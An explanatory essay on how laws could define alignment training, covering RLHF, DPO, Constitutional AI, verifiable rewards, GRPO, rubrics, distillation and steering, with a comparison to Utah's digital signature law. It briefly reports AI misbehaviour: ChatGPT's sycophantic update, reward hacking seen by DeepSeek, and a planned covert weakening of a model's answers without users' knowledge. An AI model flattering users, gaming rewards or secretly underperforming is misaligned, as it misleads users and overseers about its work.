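# How laws and standards can define alignment training methods that keep changing

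## What alignment training is and why a law would define it

Alignment training is any training meant to shape what an AI model does, refuses or values, as distinct from the training that gives the model its general ability. It is a large part of why a commercial chatbot answers politely, declines to help with a crime and keeps to a recognizable character. Laws and technical standards in Europe and the United States already refer to it with words like "fine-tuning", "reinforcement learning" and "alignment". The techniques behind those words change within a year or two, and a statute can take longer than that to pass. Its drafters have to decide what the legal term should cover.

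### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers first pre-train the model by having it predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is still awkward to use. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives the example of someone who types "What is the capital of France?" into the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI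 model. The model may reply "(2 points)", because the line looks like an exam question and exam questions often show how many points they are worth.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that first large run. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score can reflect human preferences, or it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a software test. Engineers call scores from automatic checks verifiable rewards. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect the data used in post-training, describes current recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning.

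Only some of this is alignment training. A hospital supplier might use the same software to fine-tune a model on radiological images, which adds an ability, and on examples of polite refusals, which is alignment training.

Post-training can also change a model's conduct a great deal while using far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives figures for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest version together used about 65 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3, or less than 2 percent. Yet raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The computation ratio is old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have since come to rely more on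 post-training for gains in ability.

Preference fine-tuning is alignment training that learns from judgements about which of several outputs is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a note to a neighbor whose dog barks at night. The model writes two, one that opens with a threat to call the police and a friendly one that suggests a time to talk. A person reads both and picks the friendly one. One choice teaches the model very little, so the developer collects many, on subjects including recipes, tax questions and requests for dangerous instructions. Training then makes the model's answers more like the ones people picked and less like the ones they rejected. Nobody has to write down what makes a note tactful, and choosing between two answers is easier and cheaper than writing a good one.

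In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the judges' choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an output by predicting how much the judges would like it. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons and, as Türkoğlu explains, needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. A second language model can also replace the human judges and make the comparisons from written instructions.

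### Why lawmakers take an interest

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), alignment fine-tuning is why models like ChatGPT generally refuse to help people commit crimes or produce hate speech. A legislature that wants models to start or keep refusing these requests will look at the training that creates the refusals, which is one reason a law would define that training.

Such training can also go wrong on a large scale. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company later withdrew it. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says its reinforcement learning uses reward signals from various sources. According to the company's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

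Governments can also use alignment training themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, points out that whoever runs the fine-tuning controls the preference data, the choice of annotators and the reward model. It describes governments that already use written guidelines and sets of required refusals to steer models toward state-approved narratives. A law might therefore require alignment training, restrict it, or only make developers describe it, and any of these laws would need a term for it.

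### Four jobs for one definition

A small error in a statute's definition changes people's legal obligations to one another. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, therefore treats definitions as legal tools, not technical descriptions.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should cover. Over-inclusion is common in this field. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected one hundred official definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions had wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator. His example of under-inclusion is a rule on abusive images that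 defines AI by reference to generative adversarial networks, a common way to generate images in 2018. By 2024 most image generators were diffusion models, which the rule would have missed.

The harm from a definition that is too narrow or too broad depends on how the law uses it. A hypothetical statute might require any developer that uses preference fine-tuning to have an outside laboratory test the model before release. The definition of preference fine-tuning would then determine which developers have this duty. If it is too narrow, a model trained with an unfamiliar method could reach the public untested. If it is too broad, a school that fine-tunes a homework helper on its teachers' ratings would have to pay for laboratory testing it does not need.

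The same term could also define an exemption. A law might require businesses that adapt someone else's model to register with a regulator, unless their only change is preference fine-tuning. Under this law, a broader definition of the term would mean that fewer businesses have to register. A broad definition would exempt a firm that used comparisons to train away a model's refusals, while a narrow one would require a florist to register because it had adjusted its chatbot's tone by a newer method. Before choosing a broad definition "to be safe", a drafter has to know whether the term will be used to impose a requirement or grant an exemption.

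Errors in a definition harm individuals most when it defines a crime. Suppose it is a crime to carry out preference fine-tuning that makes a model more willing to explain how to build explosives. If the definition is too narrow, a defendant who used some other technique would escape conviction. If it covers any feedback on a model's answers, a quarry engineer could be prosecuted for clicking thumbs-up on a good explanation of blasting charges. A vague definition could also violate due process. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court decision that a statute does so if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at what it forbids.

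Finally, the definition determines what a developer must disclose. If a law required developers to publish a description of all preference fine-tuning, a company whose new method fell outside a narrow definition could truthfully write "none", and readers would conclude that nobody had shaped the model's behavior. That may be worse than having no rule. A very broad definition would produce hundreds of pages on minor adjustments, making the important choices hard to find and perhaps exposing trade secrets. Which part of the process the rule names also matters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) holds that the training record should cover who the annotators were, how the developer selected them and how far they agreed with one another. It treats the reward model as a separate item that needs its own validation. A developer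 that switches to DPO no longer has a reward model to report on but still has annotators, and a rule written around the reward model would not cover them.

Weitzel advises lawmakers to err toward over-inclusion for autonomous weapons, where the worst outcome is that a developer engineers around the rule, and toward under-inclusion for fields like telemarketing, where a few unwanted calls matter less than costs for every app developer. This advice is sensible, but it works only if lawmakers apply it clause by clause, because a broadly worded exemption in a weapons law would exclude the systems that the law is meant to control.

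### Three ways to define the same training

A mechanism-based definition describes how a technique works or what parts it has. For preference fine-tuning it might read:

> "Preference fine-tuning" means using reinforcement learning to raise the scores a model's outputs receive from a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

An engineer can check a training run against this sentence in an afternoon. Schuett rates definitions of technical approaches as precise and practicable for that reason, but marks their flexibility "unknown" because nobody can be sure that today's approaches will still be in use. His own example, a definition of reinforcement learning based on learning from reward signals, is both too broad and too narrow. It covers game-playing programs that need no regulation, as he says, and it would not cover DPO, which does not use reinforcement learning.

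A purpose-based definition turns on what the technique is used for or what its user intends:

> "Preference fine-tuning" means any further training a developer carries out to make a model's outputs more like those that people judge to be better.

This wording covers DPO as easily as RLHF. It also covers supervised fine-tuning on model answers, which involves no comparisons, so the definition is already broader than its subject. Purpose is also hard to prove, because one training run can serve several purposes and the developer is best placed to say which it intended.

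Anthropic's public descriptions of its training have shifted from methods toward goals. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that post-training for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, aimed to make it helpful, honest and harmless, and used techniques including reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. The entry for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, mentions "substantial post-training" and the goal of behavior in line with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution, without naming a technique. The newer wording will stay accurate through almost any change of method, but readers cannot learn from it whether people compared any outputs during training.

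An outcome-based definition turns on the effect or measured result, whatever produced it:

> "Preference fine-tuning" means any change to a model after which a panel of judges, comparing old and new answers to the same 1,000 requests, prefers the new ones at least 60 percent of the time.

This definition ignores the developer's method and motive, and a regulator can run the test itself. But a developer may pass the 60 percent line just by training a larger base model, and one that tries to make its model more agreeable and fails will fall below it. The result also depends heavily on the panel and the requests. InstructGPT learned from about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers, who did not represent everyone the model would affect. Türkoğlu reports that in one test, InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect.

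Schuett similarly sorts definitions of AI systems by how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do, and he recommends combining them. A statute on training could also combine kinds of definition, for instance by naming both a purpose and a measured result.

### Technology-neutral drafting and the catch-all

A rule is technology-neutral if it does not depend on, or favor, one technique. Legal scholars disagree about how far any rule can achieve this, but Cavello and colleagues explain its appeal with a case from telecommunications. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits. Networks that send data in packets later proved hard to classify because the drafters had written the technology of their day into the law's categories. Purpose-based and outcome-based definitions usually come closer to neutrality than mechanism-based ones, but they are not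 automatically neutral. The outcome-based example above assumes a model that answers requests, so it would be hard to apply to one that steers a robot.

Neutral wording is broad, and according to Weitzel, broad wording gives authority to agencies and judges, who may respond faster than a legislature, but it leaves developers less sure what the law requires of them. Cavello and colleagues note that the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret statutory terms, so more now depends on the words Congress chooses.

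Many drafters list the techniques they know and add a phrase such as "or other similar techniques" to cover new ones. If a statute lists "reinforcement learning from human feedback or other similar techniques", a lawyer for the regulator will say that DPO is similar because it uses the same human comparisons toward the same end. The developer's lawyer will answer that it is not similar because it lacks both the reinforcement learning and the reward model. Both descriptions of DPO are correct, and the statute gives a court no test for deciding which similarities count.

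The reward model is therefore a convenient test case for definitions. Suppose a legislature writes a rule on preference fine-tuning while RLHF is the standard method, and developers then drop the reward model but keep shaping their models' behavior as before. A definition passes the test if it still covers the people the rule was meant for, without covering everyone else, and if developers can still tell in advance whether the rule applies to them.

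## How preference fine-tuning changed between 2017 and 2026

Since 2017, developers have found ways to do without each main part of RLHF: the human judges, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They have rarely dropped all three at once, and they may train a single model with both a method from 2017 and one from 2025.

### Comparing clips of a simulated robot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied RLHF to Atari video games and simulated robots, before it was used for language. They wanted to train behavior that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or capture in a scoring rule, such as a backflip. A contractor watched two clips of a program's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. A neural network learned from these choices to predict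 a score for any piece of behavior, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the program to earn high predicted scores.

The score-predicting network, the ancestor of today's reward models, saved human labor. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch in full. Because the network supplied the scores, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's interactions. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors also kept judging new behavior during training, which stopped the program from exploiting the network's mistakes.

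To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Applied to a chatbot, it is:

> P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the user's prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The reward r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. P is the probability that a judge prefers y₁, and exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The formula simplifies to:

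> P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability that the higher-scoring one wins. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95 percent. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Because only the gap counts, adding 100 points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. DPO later used this property.

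To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The usual measure of error, or loss, is −log P for each choice, where log is the natural logarithm. If the judge picked the friendly note about the barking dog, the loss is about 0.31 when the reward model gave that note a 73 percent chance, and about 1.31 when it gave it 27 percent. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless judges by assuming that one response in ten was random.

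### Reward minus a penalty

OpenAI brought the method to a general-purpose chatbot in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI produced a starting model by supervised fine-tuning on them. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a second set of 33,000. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels.

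Any two of the labelers who produced the training data agreed about 73 percent of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices learns a kind of average preference that may not match any single labeler's.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer adjusts the chatbot to maximize the average value of this quantity:

> r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second term, π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, which stays frozen throughout, would give the same answer. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an answer has become twice as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for producing it is 0.69β. The average is taken over the prompts in the dataset and the answers that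 the chatbot produces. This average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The 2017 method had no such penalty. A chatbot needs one because its reward model was trained on answers that resemble the starting model's, so the reward model's scores become unreliable on very different text. Without a penalty, the chatbot could learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The penalty also keeps the chatbot from settling on a few high-scoring answers. The standard version of InstructGPT had one more term, which rewarded the model for predicting pre-training text, because reinforcement learning alone had worsened its results on some public language tests.

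### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF is often unstable, and it requires the developer to train several models and generate new answers throughout the process. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that DPO can pursue the same objective more simply.

Their derivation begins with a question about RLHF. Suppose the reward r is known. Which chatbot would achieve the highest possible average of reward minus penalty? The answer, which we can call q, is:

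> q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers y.

Dividing the RLHF objective by −β shows why q is best. The division turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and the quantity to minimize is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β. By the definition of q, this equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and q, minus log Z(x). Training the chatbot does not change Z(x), so only the divergence can be reduced. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and q are identical.

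This does not yet give the developer a usable method, since Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give and is expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward:

> r(x, y) = β · log[q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

An answer's reward is now the sum of two terms. The first measures how much more likely the best chatbot is to give that answer than the starting model was, and the second, β · log Z(x), is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so β · log Z(x) cancels when we subtract the reward of y₂ from the reward of y₁. The formula for a judge's choice now contains only the probabilities that the two language models give to the two answers, so no separate reward model is needed.

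All that remains is to put the chatbot in training, π, in the place of q and fit it to the comparisons, exactly as OpenAI had fitted its reward model. With y₁ as the answer the judge preferred and y₂ as the one the judge rejected, the loss for one comparison is:

> −log σ(β · log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

In the barking dog example, let β be 0.1, the paper's default. If training moves the log-ratio to +0.5 for the friendly note and −0.5 for the threatening one, the friendly note becomes about 1.65 times as likely as it was at the start, and the threatening one about 0.61 times as likely. The log-ratios differ by 1, and multiplying that difference by β gives 0.1. The preference probability is σ(0.1), or about 0.525, and the loss is −log 0.525, or about 0.644. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693, so the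 model has made a little progress. A preference probability of 90 percent would require the log-ratios to differ by about 22.

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, a model that should have summarized a forum post wrote the word "when" over and over.

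DPO has no separate reward network, but the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and β times the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that rewards of this form can express every pattern of preferences that an ordinary reward model could express under Bradley-Terry. A court deciding whether DPO uses a "reward model" would find support for either answer in the same paper.

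In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding a conversation, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Variants with other loss formulas soon followed, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO. DPO was cheaper for developers, but it did not make RLHF obsolete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more mixed results from later studies, in which carefully tuned RLHF could beat DPO on harder preference data. RLHF keeps generating new answers as the chatbot changes, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of pairs.

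### AI judges

Some months before DPO, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) removed a different part of RLHF, the people who judged whether answers were harmful. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. Anthropic's crowd workers had also rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so its earlier assistant often dodged controversial questions. The new method put the aims into about ten written principles, which the company called a constitution.

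Training had two stages. In the first, a model that would help with anything answered a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then prompted it to criticize its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it, and used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels about harm.

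Constitutional AI kept the comparisons, the reward model, the reinforcement learning and, for helpfulness, the human judges. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) went further and fitted one reward model to 97,706 comparisons, all from an AI judge. A second version added the same number of human comparisons about helpfulness, and the paper describes training with it as a hybrid of human and AI feedback. How far such a model learned from "human feedback" depends on the share of comparisons that came from people.

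*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these methods change who supplies the labels but not the optimization objective. It also describes a more radical variant in which an AI judge scores each answer directly during reinforcement learning, so the developer doesn't need comparisons or a reward model fitted to them.

AI judges spread partly because of cost. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), AI feedback is much cheaper to collect than human feedback, and early studies found that it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. Another reason, according to CSET, is that people find a model's work harder to judge as it gets longer and better, and they may end up rewarding answers that merely look good. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that designers still choose the principles that AI judges apply, and that these are specific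 enough to carry some of the designers' own preferences. A few employees who write a constitution can thus take over the role of a crowd of annotators, and a rule about how annotators are selected would not cover those employees.

### Scores from automatic checks

For some tasks, a developer needs no judge of any kind. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete post-training recipe with its data and code. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a stage they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

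This last stage trained the model in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The instruction training shows that verifiable rewards can shape conduct as well as ability. If a user asks for exactly three paragraphs without commas, a short program can check whether the model obeyed.

In the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, most of the improvement in chat quality came from DPO, while the improvement in mathematics came from the verifiable rewards. The model's score on a test of chat quality rose from 30.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after the verifiable rewards. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after the verifiable rewards. Its average over six safety tests changed little, from 87.7 to 85.5 to 86.7 across the same stages.

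*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied more heavily on automatic checks. The company trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. One rule rewarded correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and another rewarded the required format. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good.

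DeepSeek also used a simpler way to turn scores into training signals. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, relies on an additional network that estimates how well the model should be doing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. The model answers the same question several times, 16 times in DeepSeek's case, and training compares each answer's score with those of the others:

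> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ, its "advantage", determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several refinements that followed within the year. One of them, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation, so a statute that had copied the formula from DeepSeek's paper would already have failed to cover it.

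GRPO can use scores from any source. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought back reward models for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. To train the reward model for helpfulness, the company had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained the reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe", without comparisons. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

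### Rubrics and teachers

A simple program can't check whether a note to a neighbor is tactful. For tasks like this, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have an AI judge mark each answer against it. A rubric for the note might give 3 points for avoiding threats, 2 for describing the problem clearly and 1 for suggesting a time to talk. A note that meets only the first two criteria scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Reinforcement learning can use this score directly, without anyone comparing two notes or fitting a reward model to preferences. The criteria can also come from a longer document about a model's intended conduct, such as a constitution or a specification.

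*OPD Before RL* (2026) combines rubrics with on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's finished answers, but in on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself. At each word or word fragment, training moves the student's probabilities for every possible continuation toward the teacher's. Only the teacher is given the rubric, so the student learns to write as if it had the rubric too. The student gets guidance at every word, whereas reinforcement learning would give it one score for the whole answer. Once imitation stops producing gains, the method switches to GRPO with an AI judge's rubric scores.

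A developer who stopped after the first stage would have changed the student's behavior without judges, comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. The teacher may still have learned from human comparisons, in which case those comparisons also influence the student, though its developer may never have seen them or learned who made them.

This technique is now used outside research. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, with the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary rather than only a shortlist of likely words. The survey also lists several software packages with ready-made on-policy distillation, so smaller companies can use it too.

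### Before post-training and after it

Developers can also shape a model's conduct during pre-training by choosing which text to train on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a 2021 experiment by Ngo and colleagues, who wrote a set of trigger phrases and removed documents that a language model was likely to continue with one of those phrases. A model trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but was slightly worse at predicting language. Such filtering is alignment training, even though it happens before post-training. The same paper cites a finding that efforts to make models less toxic can also make them worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

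Activation steering changes how a finished model behaves while it is answering. A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. The developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at some layer. One way to find a vector for politeness is to run the model on polite and rude texts and take the average difference between the activations. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector. Steering can produce the same change in behavior as training, but the word "training" doesn't fit it well.

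Anthropic planned to use steering in a commercial product in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the plan from the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. For requests related to building highly capable AI, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains only a small set of weights. Users would not have known that their answers were weaker.

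Anthropic later changed this policy. A version of Anthropic's card describes classifiers, separate models that detect such requests. When they detect one in the company's own apps, an older model answers and the user sees a notice. This safeguard changes the answer a user receives without changing Fable 5 itself.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

Human preferences still play a part, according to the same system card, which also covers the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It does not say how it uses the preferences, which could go into a reward model, DPO or tests after training. The passage on post-training gives only a goal, as the entry for Claude Opus 5.5 later did, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the training methods among the things Anthropic has not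 disclosed.

The public evidence is therefore uneven. There is good evidence that Anthropic uses human preference selection, and good second-hand evidence that DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation. The latest clear statement about AI feedback is Anthropic's October 2025 description of Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence for rubric scores comes from research papers, and the experiment on filtering pre-training text is five years old. Laboratories may well use all of these methods on their newest models, but outsiders cannot confirm it. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can tell from Claude Fable 5's card whether it ever had a reward model, and a regulator would need to know that to apply a definition based on reward models.

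### Sorting the methods

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, August 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to classify such methods. It covers 48 ways to adapt an existing model, many of them unrelated to alignment, and sorts them by mechanism (what changes in the system), goal, the data they need, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and the type of model.

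In the taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues, RLHF, DPO and verifiable rewards share one mechanism, "parametric update", because they all adjust the model's weights. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave the loss formula and the reward design out of the mechanism category, so a developer that switched from RLHF to DPO would keep the same mechanism. Distillation and activation steering each have their own mechanism, and the effects of activation steering are classed as transient.

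The other dimensions separate methods that share a mechanism. RLHF and DPO usually aim at alignment and use preference pairs as data. Training with verifiable rewards usually aims at reasoning and uses tasks with checkable answers, so a regulator would ask whether the checking program works instead of asking about annotators.

Developers do not always use a method for its usual goal. Verifiable rewards are usually used to improve reasoning, but Tülu 3 used them to make a model follow instructions. Afdideh and colleagues allow for such cases and advise developers to record what they did instead of the standard profile. Their taxonomy also leaves out filters on a model's output, so it would not cover Anthropic's classifiers, though they acknowledge that these filters may matter to regulators.

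The category "parametric update" is too broad for a drafter who wants to define preference fine-tuning by its parts, so the table below uses narrower categories. In the table, "reward model" covers models that learned from people's judgements and models that learned from an AI's.

| Method | Human judges | Comparisons | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
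| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes, or AI judges | Yes | No separate one | No | Yes |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | For helpfulness only | Yes | Yes | Yes, after supervised fine-tuning | Yes |
| Direct scoring by an AI judge | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric scores from an AI judge | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
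| On-policy distillation | No, though the teacher may have had them | No | No | Not required | Yes |
| Filtering of pre-training text | No | No | No | No | Yes, during pre-training |
| Activation steering | No | No | No | No | No |

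## Electronic signature laws: from a named technique to a function

In the 1990s, lawmakers who wanted contracts to move online had to decide what would count as a signature on a computer file. Utah described one technique and its parts. By 2000, Congress had defined a signature by its purpose, and the European Union had combined the two approaches.

### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on March 9, 1995, and the legislature rewrote much of it a year later. The Act favored public-key cryptography, which it calls an "asymmetric cryptosystem". The Washington State Legislature copied Utah's model in 1996 and defined a digital signature as "a transformation of a message using an asymmetric cryptosystem". The Florida Department of State published nearly identical wording, which requires that anyone with the signer's public key be able to tell whether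 the matching private key made the signature and whether the message has changed since.

The signer's software reduces the document to a short digest and encrypts the digest with a private key that only the signer holds. The recipient decrypts the digest with the signer's public key and compares it with a fresh digest of the document. A match shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

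The mathematics cannot show who holds the key, because a forger could create a pair of keys and publish one under somebody else's name. Utah therefore licensed certification authorities, businesses that check a person's identity and issue a certificate linking the person to a public key.

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) explains that a digital signature met any legal requirement for a signature if it was "verified by reference to the public key listed in a valid certificate" from a licensed authority, the signer intended to sign, and the recipient knew of no problem with the signer's right to the key. Courts then had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate.

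The Act did not invalidate other signatures. A typed name could still count under older commercial law if its author meant it as a signature, and certification authorities could operate without a license. A newer technique outside Utah's narrow definition would therefore not have received the Act's presumptions, but it could still have produced a binding contract.

The 1995 version of Utah's law also allowed a state agency, the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, to approve particular cryptosystems and make rules about suitable algorithms, much as standards bodies now retire algorithms that have become weak. But the agency could approve only asymmetric cryptosystems, so it could not extend the same privilege to signatures made in other ways.

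Other governments soon took an interest. In April 1996, Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* listed Oregon, Hawaii, Washington, California, Georgia, Chile and Germany among those using the Act as a blueprint. Biddle counted more carefully that month. He found that at least nine American states had passed or actively considered digital signature laws, five of them with bills modeled directly on Utah's, while California had chosen a different and narrower law. He also warned that endorsing one technology might affect the development of alternatives. A member of the American Bar Association committee that had collaborated on the Act told him that most of the committee thought such legislation "simply unnecessary".

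Biddle objected mainly to the liability rules. People who signed up for a certificate had a duty to take reasonable care of their private key, and he argued that they faced potentially unlimited losses if someone misused it. But a licensed authority could cap its own liability at an amount stated in the certificate. Consumers took on far more risk than they did with a credit card.

### Eleven years of little use

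Utah licensed its first certification authority on November 19, 1997 (Jueneman 1997, *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*). The licensee was a bank subsidiary, according to American Banker's *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID*. Nance (1999) reported that in March 1999 the governor digitally signed a bill and sent it to his office manager. In May 2002, the news item *Utah Uses Digital Signatures To Eat It's Own Dog Food* described a new state service for signing business agreements with digital certificates. One rural business had used it, and state officials expected four more that week.

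By December 2005 a state senator was planning to repeal the Act. Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wanted the state to issue digital signatures with driver's licenses, but he wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that repeal was "not a bad thing since it's not being used". The repeal took effect on May 1, 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the Act was repealed because public-key technology had not caught on in the state and because Utah's commitment to a single technology conflicted with the technology-neutral laws that other states and Congress had adopted around 2000.

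Explanations differ for why so few people used these signatures. The blog Financial Cryptography (2006) blamed the Utah-style laws, which it saw as attempts to build a franchise for the industry. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, blamed the burden on customers. Online shops did not want to make buyers register for a digital ID, and a $50 cap on cardholders' liability already allowed people to shop without one. Udell's explanation is more convincing because the reluctance he describes existed throughout e-commerce, not just in the few states that had copied Utah.

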